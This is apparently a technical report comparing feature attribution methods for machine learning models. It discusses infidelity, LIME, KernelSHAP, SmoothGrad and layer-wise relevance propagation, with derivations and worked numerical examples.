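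Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method satisfied the property. For each n, from one feature to about 80% of them, they removed 100 random sets of n features from an input and correlated the predicted changes in the output with the actual ones. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion's correlation was perfect at n = 1, as it must be, and fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better when many features were removed together. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every n, which suggests that each word added to the score roughly independently of the others.

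In one example, the researchers deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order each attribution ranked them. Occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients lowered it more. Occlusion had found the pixels that mattered individually, while Integrated Gradients was better at finding pixels that mattered as a group. Which one describes the change in output correctly therefore depends on how much of the image changes.

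Correlation also does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. If every predicted change is ten times too large, the correlation is still perfect. A person who needs to know whether her score would rise by 2 points or 20 needs a measure that compares the sizes of the changes.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues made two changes to this test. They replaced correlation with squared error, which is also easier to minimise, and they allowed any distribution of perturbations where Ancona and colleagues had only set features to a baseline. Their infidelity measure is

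INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The vector I contains random amounts to subtract from the features, so x − I is the altered input. Φ is the attribution, with one number per feature. IᵀΦ is the sum of each amount times its feature's number, which is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I), and E averages the squared difference between the two over the distribution of I.

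In the linear model, subtracting 2 from a and leaving b unchanged lowers the output from 70 to 64. An attribution of (3, −2) predicts a drop of 2·3 + 0·(−2) = 6, so its squared error is 0. An attribution of (2, 0) predicts a drop of 4, so its squared error is 4. The entries of Φ are slopes, not contributions, and the formula has no intercept.

### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

For a given perturbation distribution, finding the best attribution is a least-squares problem. Write Δ(I) for the actual drop f(x) − f(x − I). Differentiating the expected squared gap with respect to Φ and setting the result to zero gives

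E[I Iᵀ] Φ = E[I Δ(I)]

These are the equations of an ordinary linear regression without an intercept, in which each perturbation is a data point, the amounts subtracted are the predictors and the drop in output is the outcome. If the matrix E[I Iᵀ] has an inverse, the solution is unique:

Φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)]

Yeh and colleagues state the result in another form, as Proposition 2.1. Let IG(f, x, I) be the model's average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x, which is Integrated Gradients before multiplication by the distances. By completeness, Δ(I) = Iᵀ IG(f, x, I), and substituting this gives

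Φ* = (∫ I Iᵀ dμ)⁻¹ (∫ I Iᵀ IG(f, x, I) dμ)

where μ is the perturbation distribution. In words, the best attribution is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients explanations, one for each altered input. The weight I Iᵀ is a matrix, and it makes each explanation count only along the direction of its own perturbation. Yeh and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, a method that averages the explanations of many noisy copies of x.

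They point out that any explanation with the same sum property would also work, although the proposition can make Integrated Gradients seem special. The regression form makes this clear because it uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

One baseline is not enough for the regression, because a single perturbation supplies only one equation, however many features there are. For the linear model and a baseline of zero, the equation is 10Φ_a + 5Φ_b = 20. The true slopes (3, −2) satisfy it, but so do (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the last pair wrongly implies that increasing b raises the output. All three pairs satisfy completeness, which fixes only the sum of the contributions. A second perturbation that lowers b by one unit raises the output by 2, so Φ_b must be −2 and, by the first equation, Φ_a must be 3.

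With d features, it takes at least d linearly independent perturbations to determine every coefficient. If the model is nonlinear, the coefficients that fit these perturbations usually don't fit further ones exactly, so the regression minimizes the average squared error over all of them.

### Known methods as special cases

Several existing attributions are optimal for some choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove four such results, and the attributions differ clearly on the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). The table gives the optimal slopes for each choice and the contributions they imply from a baseline of zero. The fourth row is an extra case, worked out here by the same regression.

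| Perturbations | Slopes Φ | Contributions | Known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features to zero | any with Φ₁ + 3Φ₂ = 1 | any that sum to 1 | Any complete attribution |
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Gradient |
| One feature at a time to zero | (1, 1/3) | (1, 1) | Occlusion |
| Either feature or both to zero, with equal probability | (2/3, 2/9) | (2/3, 2/3) | None |
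| Sets to zero, with Shapley weights | (1/2, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/2) | Shapley value |

For the fixed perturbation I = x − x₀, an attribution has zero infidelity exactly when its contributions sum to f(x) − f(x₀) (Proposition 2.2). Completeness is therefore equivalent to zero infidelity for that single perturbation.

In Proposition 2.3, the perturbation subtracts a small amount ε from one feature. As ε shrinks to zero, the optimal attribution approaches the gradient. The result determines the whole attribution only if every feature is perturbed in turn, since changing one feature gives no information about the others. For larger perturbations, Yeh and colleagues bound the infidelity of the gradient by (L²/2)·E[‖I‖⁴], where L limits how fast the gradient can change near x. If the gradient does not change, the model is locally linear and the bound is zero. Otherwise, doubling the length of every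 perturbation multiplies the bound by 16.

They also give an example of a gradient failing at a larger scale. A function of two features, a and b, rises in alternating stretches, and within each stretch it responds to only one of them. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that b has no effect. That is true for a small enough step, but raising b to 15.9 increases the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase of 2.

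Setting one feature at a time to zero recovers occlusion (Proposition 2.4), again provided that this is done for every feature. In the table, occlusion's contributions add up to 2 although the output is 1. They are still correct by occlusion's own standard, because removing either feature lowers the output by 1.

Proposition 2.5 recovers the Shapley value by removing random sets of features. A set of k out of d features has a probability proportional to

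(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of different sets of size k. The proof relies on a theorem from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Taken literally, the formula is not a probability distribution, because it is infinite for k = 0 and k = d. The empty set does no harm, as removing nothing changes nothing. The full set matters, and Sarpong and Commey describe the usual remedy, which is to require completeness as a strict condition and apply the finite weights to the remaining sets. With two features, skipping that condition would leave only single-feature removals, and the answer would be occlusion's (1, 1) instead of the Shapley value's (1/2, 1/2).

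The extra row is a case with no exact solution. Each of the three possible removals lowers the output by 1. The best contributions, 2/3 each, predict drops of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3, so each prediction is off by 1/3 and the lowest possible infidelity is 1/9. This minimum is useful because it measures how much of the model's behaviour under these changes no two contributions can capture.

### The 2019 experiments

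Yeh and colleagues used the framework to design two new attributions for images. The noisy baseline adds Gaussian noise to a fixed baseline, so the attribution has to predict the change in output for many slightly different reference images. Square removal blanks out square patches of varying size and position. Yeh and colleagues argue that deleting scattered pixels is not very informative, because the surrounding pixels preserve most of what the deleted ones showed. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues made a similar change to Sensitivity-n by removing whole segments of an image, and found that the results had a higher signal-to-noise ratio on high-dimensional datasets.

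The experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). Each score is an average over 50 images, with infidelity estimated from 1,000 sampled perturbations, and lower scores are better. The first column of results below shows scores for slopes against noisy-baseline perturbations, and the others show scores for contributions against square removal. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by weighted regression.

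| Explanation | MNIST, slopes | MNIST, contributions | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
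| KernelSHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimum for the perturbation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The attributions in the bottom row have the lowest infidelity throughout the table, as Yeh and colleagues expected, because they minimise it by construction. When they switched to the perturbations of Proposition 2.5, the Shapley method had the lowest infidelity instead. The comparison still shows how far the popular methods were from the best possible attributions for the same perturbations. Integrated Gradients had about four times the infidelity of the square-removal optimum on MNIST and about seven times on CIFAR-10.

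The most informative result is the effect of smoothing, which nobody had tuned to these perturbations. Averaging explanations over nearby inputs lowered infidelity in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. In a separate test on MNIST, however, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose as the smoothing radius grew.

According to the appendix, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave it the best score before computing infidelity. This is fair to methods that report only relative importance, but it weakens the table as evidence about the size of changes. Like correlation, the resulting score ignores scale, so an explanation with every number ten times too large would score as well as one with the correct numbers.

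The rescaling also limits how bad a score can be. Multiplying any explanation by zero gives a blank one that predicts no change, so a rescaled explanation should never score worse than a blank one, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10, three unsmoothed methods scored within 0.04 of each other, near 16. They may all have been close to the score of a blank explanation, which would mean they predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing a square. The table doesn't include that score, so this is unconfirmed.

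Two further tests are less circular. One checked whether explanations depend on the trained model at all, by randomising the last layer of an image classifier and comparing explanations before and after. A good explanation should change, so a low rank correlation between the two is better. Every method had a correlation of 0.18 or less when the signs of the values were kept. With signs ignored, the four gradient-based methods had correlations between 0.57 and 0.62, while the square-removal optimum had 0.28. Minimising infidelity does not directly reward a low correlation, so this result is some independent evidence for the approach.

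The other test compared an ordinary MNIST classifier with one trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. Every explanation had lower infidelity on the resistant classifier. The gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and the square-removal optimum's fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to smoother gradients, which fits the bound on the gradient's infidelity. But infidelity is measured in squared units of the output, so a classifier whose output changes less will also have lower scores, even if its explanations are no more accurate relative to the size of those changes.

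### The study with 16 people

Yeh and colleagues also asked whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption naming one of the two animals in the other. By changing how often the photograph matched the caption in training, they obtained one model that relied on the photograph and another that relied on the caption. They confirmed this by testing the models on each half separately. The photograph model was right 90% of the time with only the photograph and 50% with only the caption, while the caption model was right 50% of the time with only the photograph and 98% with only the caption.

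Sixteen participants each did eight tasks, one for every combination of two models and four explanations. In each task, they saw a picture with a matching caption, the model's prediction and an explanation, and had to work out whether the model was using the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
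| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimum for removing either half | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues take this as support for the measure, but all the evidence comes from the explanation that minimizes infidelity. Sixteen people each judged two models, giving 32 answers per explanation. With the three existing methods, people gave 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With the infidelity-minimizing explanation, they gave 28.

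The optimum had a large advantage because its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the picture, and participants had to say which half mattered. Its total over each half equals the change in output from removing that half, so it contained the answer almost directly. Its infidelity of 0.00 was also guaranteed for any model, because two perturbations that do not overlap give only two equations, and some choice of the thousands of pixel values will always satisfy both.

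The study still supports the limited claim that, when the designer of an explanation knows which change the user is asking about, an explanation built around that change helps far more than a general-purpose heat map. It does not show that a lower infidelity score would help with a question the designer had not anticipated. Testing that would require measuring infidelity with one set of perturbations and quizzing people about another.

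### Who chooses the perturbations

One objection is that infidelity's ranking of methods depends on the perturbation distribution. The gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value are each optimal for some choice of distribution, so a critic could say that choosing the distribution amounts to choosing which method ranks best.

Yeh and colleagues address this in their definition, where I stands for "meaningful perturbations of interest". The user chooses the perturbations to reflect what they want to know. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly advise choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use a black background for digits and, for DNA, either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. An applicant who could pay off a debt and a regulator who wants to compare her with the average applicant are asking about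 different changes, so there is no reason to expect the same list of numbers to suit both.

This reply is persuasive but limited. Reproducing outputs also requires choosing a neighbourhood, and infidelity at least makes the choice of perturbations part of its definition. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes one should state its assumptions.

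The reply works less well when the user has no particular change in mind, or when the change she names produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Gevaert and colleagues note that masking pixels can do this to an image by introducing artificial patterns. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* turns to axioms because none of the empirical tests considered could distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the perturbation. So even people who agree that attributions should explain differences disagree about whether measuring differences is a good way to choose between attributions.

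A user who cares about only one change doesn't need an attribution, because she can run the model on the altered input and get the exact answer. An attribution is useful when she wants a summary of many possible changes. The lowest achievable infidelity over those changes then measures how much a summary with one number per feature has to leave out.

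## When the two targets give the same attribution

A linear surrogate consists of slopes and a constant, and an attribution keeps only the slopes. The function-value target and the difference target can therefore give different attributions only if the treatment of the constant changes the slopes, which it often doesn't. The derivation below is this report's own and assumes only a linear surrogate and squared loss.

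### The identity between the two metrics

As in the definition of infidelity, let I be the vector of amounts subtracted from the features, so that x − I is the altered input. Write the surrogate's value at that input as b − wᵀI, where w holds the slopes and b is the surrogate's value at x. (The intercept c in the earlier formula was the surrogate's value when every feature is zero. For given slopes, b determines c and c determines b, so freeing one frees the other.)

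The slopes predict that the output will drop by wᵀI. The part of the actual drop that they miss is

r = f(x) − f(x − I) − wᵀI

and infidelity is E[r²]. If we compare outputs instead, the surrogate's error at the altered input is

(b − wᵀI) − f(x − I) = b − f(x) + r

The causal local explanation metric at x is the average square of this error, which splits into two parts:

E[(b − f(x) + r)²] = Var(r) + (b − f(x) + E[r])²

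For an anchored surrogate, b equals f(x), and the left-hand side is E[r²]. The causal metric and infidelity are then equal for every model, set of slopes and perturbation distribution.

With a free intercept, the best choice is b = f(x) − E[r], which makes the second part zero. The score falls to Var(r), which equals infidelity minus (E[r])². A free intercept removes any error in the predicted changes that is the same for every perturbation. If the slopes understate every drop by 5 points, infidelity is 25, but a surrogate with b set 5 points below f(x) reproduces every altered output exactly.

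The split also covers surrogates that someone else has already fitted. The formula with the wrong intercept of 40 has b = 60 where the model returns 70. Its slopes are correct, so r is always zero and its infidelity is 0. Its causal score is 100.

The identity for anchored surrogates holds for any loss that depends only on the error, and at least one group has used it without mentioning it. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, score image heat maps with what they call the causal local explanation metric. A heat map has no constant, so they use the model's output at the explained image as the constant and average the absolute error over nearby images. That score is the average size of r, so although it has the other metric's name, it is infidelity with absolute error instead of squared error.

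### When the slopes coincide

Each target has its own best slopes. Write Δ for the actual drop f(x) − f(x − I). An anchored surrogate has the slopes that minimise infidelity, which solve

E[I Iᵀ] w = E[I Δ]

A surrogate with a free intercept minimises Var(r), and its slopes solve

Cov(I) w = Cov(I, Δ)

where Cov(I) is the covariance matrix of the perturbations and Cov(I, Δ) lists each feature's covariance with the drop. The first is a regression through the origin, and the second is the same regression with a constant. Assume that both matrices have inverses, so that each solution is unique. Subtracting one system from the other gives

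w_difference − w_value = (f(x) − b) · E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I]

where b is the value at x of the surrogate with the free intercept. The gap between the two attributions is the amount by which that surrogate misses the model's output at x, multiplied by a rescaled version of the average perturbation.

So the slopes coincide if and only if the perturbations average to zero or the free fit passes through f(x). A model that is linear throughout the neighbourhood meets the second condition, because the correct slopes leave r at zero and the best constant is then f(x).

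### A centred example

Take f = x² at x = 1, and let I be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The altered inputs are 0.5 and 1.5, where the model returns 0.25 and 2.25. The best slope is 2, which is also the gradient, and it stays 2 whatever constant the surrogate has:

| Surrogate's value at x | Slope | Prediction at 0.5 | Prediction at 1.5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no constant) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5625 |
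| 1 (anchored) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| 1.25 (free) | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The anchored surrogate's error, 0.0625, is also the infidelity of the slope. The surrogate with the free intercept matches both altered outputs exactly, because a line with a free slope and intercept can fit any two points, but it returns 1.25 at x, where the model returns 1. The intercept equals the curve's average over the neighbourhood, which is higher than the value in the middle because the curve bends upwards. For a smooth model and small noise, this gap is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the noise. In this example, halving the perturbations to ±0.25 reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.0625.

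A user who wants the model's outputs might prefer either line, depending on the input. At 1.5, the free line matches the model exactly and the anchored line is 0.25 too low. At 0.9, the model returns 0.81, the anchored line gives 0.80, and the free line gives 1.05. But both lines have the same slope, so a user who sees only the attribution doesn't have to choose between them.

Plumb and colleagues define their metric with a distribution centred on x, and they used Gaussian noise with mean zero in their experiments. Under that noise, the linear surrogate with the lowest causal score has the same slopes as the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Existing methods may still rank differently under the two targets, because the causal score also counts errors in the constant.

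### Removing features

Deleting a word or greying out a patch can only remove something from the input, so these perturbations cannot average to zero. With them, the two targets give the same attribution only if the free fit passes through f(x).

Suppose the model is f = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The model returns 1 with both features present and 0 otherwise, so removing either feature, or both, lowers the output by 1. The table shows the attributions from several fits, along with each surrogate's value at the input and with both features removed.

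| Fit | Inputs used | Attribution | Surrogate at (1, 1) | Surrogate at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target | Three removals | (2/3, 2/3) | 1 | −1/3 |
| Value target, free intercept | Three removals | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Value target, free intercept | Three removals and x | (1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Value target, no intercept | Three removals and x | (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Three removals and x, exact at both ends | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 |
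| Gradient | Tiny changes around x | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The first row is the same least-squares compromise as for min(x₁, x₂) earlier, because the product of two inputs equals their minimum when each is 0 or 1.

The second row uses the same three inputs but fits outputs with a free intercept. All three outputs are 0, so the best surrogate is 0 everywhere and neither feature gets any credit. The surrogate has no error on the three altered inputs, but this would be true for any model, because two slopes and a constant can match any three outputs here. At x, the surrogate is off by 1, and by the gap formula this error accounts for the whole difference between (0, 0) and (2/3, 2/3).

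Adding the unaltered input x to the sample gives the regression one output of 1 to fit. With all four inputs weighted equally, the best surrogate is −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2, where each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent. It is off by 1/4 at every input. The attribution for the difference target stays at (2/3, 2/3), because the changes in input and output are both zero at x. The two targets therefore still disagree when x is in the sample, though by less.

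The Shapley value has the same slopes as the free fit on four inputs but an offset of 0 instead of −1/4. The split is equal, as it was for min(x₁, x₂), because whichever feature is added last contributes the whole 1. The gradient is (1, 1) because a tiny decrease in either feature, while the other stays near 1, lowers the output by the same amount.

For the same model and explained input as in the table, the two targets agree if we replace removal with independent Gaussian noise around (1, 1). The drop is then I₁ + I₂ − I₁I₂. The product term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with either feature, so both targets give (1, 1) for noise of any width. The free surrogate also passes through the output at x.

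### More features, and LIME's weights

The disagreement looks mild in the example because it has only two features. For a product of d features, all equal to 1, with equal weight on all 2ᵈ combinations of present and absent features, the value target with a free intercept gives each feature 1/2^(d−1), the difference target gives 2/(d + 1), and the Shapley value gives 1/d.

| Number of features | Value target, free intercept | Difference target | Shapley value | Free surrogate's value at x |
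|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With ten features, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations return 0. A surrogate that returns nearly 0 everywhere summarizes those outputs very well, but it gives about 0.01 for the one prediction it is supposed to explain. The equal-weight fit gives the Banzhaf value, which *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* describes as a Shapley value with uniform weights on the preceding subsets. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that LIME's regression can produce either the Banzhaf or the Shapley value, depending on how it weights the altered copies. With other weights, it gives the effect of removing each feature alone or of including each feature alone.

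LIME's usual weights favour copies close to the original, which brings the two targets' attributions closer together. If distance is the Euclidean distance between lists of ones and zeros, each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by a = exp(−1/σ²). In the two-feature example, the value target with a free intercept gives each feature 1/(1 + a), and the difference target gives (1 + a)/(1 + 2a). These are 1/2 and 2/3 when a = 1, and 0.80 and 0.83 when a = 1/4. As a approaches zero, both approach 1, the effect of removing one feature alone.

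With a narrow kernel, the choice of target makes little difference, but the explanation also covers less, because copies with several features removed get very little weight. A narrow kernel also wastes samples. If each copy is missing a random half of its words, very few copies lie close to the original, and those few determine the fit.

The two targets are also likely to agree when features do not interact. A text classifier that adds up a score for each word is linear in which words are present, so every fit with an intercept recovers the same scores. The shallow film-review network that Ancona and colleagues tested seems to have been close to additive, so the choice of target should matter little for it.

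### Intercepts in LIME

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats fitting an intercept in LIME as optional. Its analysis fits one but keeps only the feature weights as the attribution. LIME's software also fits an intercept by default. Both therefore fit function values with a free intercept, so the weights may differ from those that best predict changes from x.

Omitting LIME's intercept forces the surrogate to return 0 when every feature is absent, whatever the model returns there. This does not make LIME a method for explaining changes. In the product example, the model does return 0 there, so the constraint is harmless in that respect, and the fit gives the (1/3, 1/3) in the table. If the model is instead 50 + x₁x₂, the equal-weight fit without an intercept gives each feature about 33.7, though removing a feature never changes the output by more than 1. With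 an intercept, the attribution remains (1/2, 1/2), and anchoring the surrogate at x still gives (2/3, 2/3). Adding a constant to the model does not change the attribution for either target when it is properly fitted, so the version without an intercept meets neither target.

A user can check how much the choice of target matters for a given LIME explanation by comparing the model's output with the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which the software reports along with the weights. The gap between them is the factor f(x) − b in the formula above. If it is close to zero, the difference target would have given much the same weights, provided the average perturbation is not rescaled by a very large factor. The formula holds exactly only for plain weighted least squares. By default, the software adds a ridge penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, although the effect should be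 small with many samples.

### KernelSHAP's two constraints

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a regression that looks almost the same as LIME's. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* chose its weights so that the solution would have a property called local accuracy, which means that the surrogate must equal the model's output at x. These are the weights that become infinite when all features or none are removed, and the infinite values act as two hard constraints:

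φ₀ = f(all features absent)

φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x)

Here φ₀ is the offset and the other φs are the attributions. In practice, one uses the constraints to eliminate two unknowns and fits the rest by ordinary weighted regression. For the product of two features, the constraints set the offset to 0 and the sum of the attributions to 1. The function is 0 on both single-feature inputs, so the best fit gives each feature an attribution of 1/2.

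The constraint at x anchors the surrogate. By the identity, matching the outputs of the other combinations is then the same problem as matching the changes from x, so KernelSHAP meets both targets for its own perturbations and weights. The constraint at the empty input gives completeness, because the attributions must sum to f(x) minus the output at the baseline. An anchored surrogate does not need this second constraint. The difference target in the first row of the table lacks it, and its contributions sum to 4/3.

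Requiring completeness makes the fit worse. Over the three removals with equal weights, the Shapley value predicts drops of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and its infidelity is 1/6, compared with 1/9 for (2/3, 2/3). Someone who cares about removing everything at once will accept the worse fit, but there is no obvious reason to accept it if all three removals matter equally.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* criticises LIME because its heuristic weights can violate local accuracy. The gap formula shows that such a violation changes only the surrogate's value at x when perturbations average to zero, but also changes the attribution when perturbations are removals.

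### LIME with Gaussian noise

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that shows the centred case in a real method, C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on x and fits a linear formula by least squares, without distance weights, a penalty or standard LIME's binning of continuous values. The paper compares C-LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over the same kind of noisy inputs without fitting a surrogate.

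Both methods give the same slopes on average:

w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(a, f(a))

where a is a noisy input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. For C-LIME, this is the standard least-squares solution. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, a theorem about Gaussian variables by which Cov(a, f(a)) equals Σ times the average gradient. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves the average gradient.

The proof fits an intercept, although Agarwal and colleagues say that they are interested only in the feature weights. The fitted surrogate is

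g(a) = E[f(a)] + wᵀ(a − x)

Its value at x is the model's average output over the neighbourhood, which usually differs from f(x). In the x² example, the average was 1.25 and f(x) was 1. This difference doesn't affect the attribution because the noise is centred. For the same reason, the difference target gives these slopes too, so SmoothGrad is the attribution with the lowest infidelity under Gaussian noise. This result is derived here and is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' finding that smoothing an explanation usually lowers its infidelity.

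The equality holds on average over the noise, so the two methods can still differ on a finite sample. Agarwal and colleagues tested how quickly they converge, using small neural networks trained on simulated data with two features, financial records of Polish companies, and online shopping sessions. With noise of variance 1, the two methods' explanations were about equal after 100 noisy inputs, far fewer than the theory required. They converged faster when the noise was smaller, and more slowly for a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

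Sampling also creates a small gap between the two targets, because a finite set of random perturbations rarely averages to exactly zero. Drawing the perturbations in opposite pairs, I and −I, removes this gap. The result does not extend to LIME on text or image patches, where each perturbation removes part of the input.

### Eight methods under one framework

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that eight popular methods all approximate the model near x and differ only in their neighbourhoods and loss functions. The details of their proofs suggest that this does not favour the function-value target, even though approximating a function ordinarily means reproducing its outputs.

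Four of the eight methods (SmoothGrad, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input) match the model's gradients. Han and colleagues prove that a surrogate with zero gradient-matching loss equals the model only up to an unknown constant. They propose recovering the constant from the model's output at zero, which works when the model is linear. For x² explained at x = 1, this would give the line 2x, which equals 2 at that point, while the model's output is 1.

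Their table lists occlusion under squared error, alongside LIME and KernelSHAP. But in the proof, the surrogate for occlusion has to match the drop in output when one feature goes to zero, not the output itself. In the product example, occlusion gives (1, 1) because removing either feature lowers the output by 1, but fitting outputs with one feature kept at a time gives (0, 0) because the output is 0 with either feature alone.

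The remaining three methods, C-LIME, LIME and KernelSHAP, fit outputs. Fitting differences instead would give the same attribution for C-LIME, because its noise is centred, and for KernelSHAP, because its surrogate is anchored. Of the three, only LIME can give a different attribution if the target changes.

Han and colleagues also compared explanations of 100 predictions by a neural network that estimates life expectancy from country data. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave similar numbers, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients formed a separate group. The first group estimates contributions and the second estimates slopes, and the target seems to have made little difference. This evidence is weaker because the network may have been nearly linear, and all properly fitted targets give the same attribution on a linear model. The network's mean squared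 error on test data was only 16% lower than that of a linear regression (0.0000823 against 0.0000980).

### What the zero-coefficient surrogate shows

Plumb and colleagues used a surrogate with zero slopes and a constant equal to f(x) as a cautionary example. This surrogate is anchored, so its causal score and its infidelity both equal the average squared change in the model's output. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer outputs over changes in outputs as the target.

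With a free intercept and uncentred perturbations, the surrogate that best fits the function values can have slopes of zero. In the product example with three removals, this surrogate is the constant 0, which has zero error on the altered inputs. However, its all-zero attribution has an infidelity of 1, because it predicts no change for three removals that each lower the output by 1.

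## Whether the constant part of the output needs explaining

Adding 10 to a model's output raises every prediction by 10 but leaves the differences between predictions unchanged. An attribution of differences therefore stays the same, while an explanation of the output itself must include the extra 10. The model f = 50 + 3a − 2b outputs 70 at a = 10 and b = 5, and a method can treat the constant 50 in three ways. A surrogate model can keep it in the intercept. A comparison with a baseline cancels it, because both outputs contain it. A method can also divide the full 70 between a and b, so that their attributions include the 50.

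With either an intercept or a baseline of zero, a gets 30 and b gets −10. Spreading the constant across the features changes those numbers, so most of the disagreement is about whether to spread it.

Whether the constant means anything depends on the scale of the output. If a lender approves every score above zero, adding 10 to every score turns some refusals into approvals. But many classifiers convert class scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, and adding 10 to every class's score doesn't change those probabilities. The zero point of any one class's score is therefore arbitrary, and if a method divides the whole score among the features, part of what it divides is an arbitrary amount that training happened to produce.

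### Relevances that sum to the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best-known method for dividing an output in full. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a constraint: the relevances in every layer of the network must sum to f(x). The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x). Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, until all of it reaches the input features. They compare the constraint to a conservation law. Their basic rule is

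R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_i is the activation of a neuron i that feeds it, and w_ik is the weight of the connection between them. Each feeding neuron receives a share in proportion to what it sent forward.

Conservation does little to determine the relevance of each feature, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. One could divide its output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The relevances would sum to the output, but they would all have the same sign as the output, so no feature could count as evidence against the prediction. Bach and colleagues find it more meaningful to give each feature its own term plus an equal share of the constant.

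Another version of the basic rule includes the neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs, in the denominator. The inputs then receive a share of the relevance equal to 1 − bias/total, and the bias receives the rest. If the bias is negative and the total positive, the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had.

The table compares these options on a single neuron, max(0, 50 + 3a − 2b), again at a = 10 and b = 5. This is the model above with negative outputs set to zero.

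| Treatment of the constant 50 | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias keeps its share | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| In proportion to the terms, 30 and −10 | 105 | −35 | 70 |
| In proportion to their absolute sizes | 52.5 | 17.5 | 70 |
| Measured from the nearest input with output zero | 48.5 | 21.5 | 70 |

Four of the five rows conserve relevance, but even the sign of b's relevance differs among them. Increasing b by 1 lowers the output by 2, yet b's relevance is positive in three rows.

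Equal shares also give credit to features that the model doesn't use. If a third, unused feature is added, it gets 16.7 points, and b drops from 15 to 6.7 although nothing about b has changed. Proportional shares avoid this, but they can become very large when the terms nearly cancel. At a = 7 and b = 10, the terms are 21 and −20, the output is 51, and the shares are 1,071 and −1,020. Bach and colleagues note that relevances can grow without bound when the denominator is small. They add a stabilising constant to the denominator, but this absorbs some relevance and so breaks conservation again.

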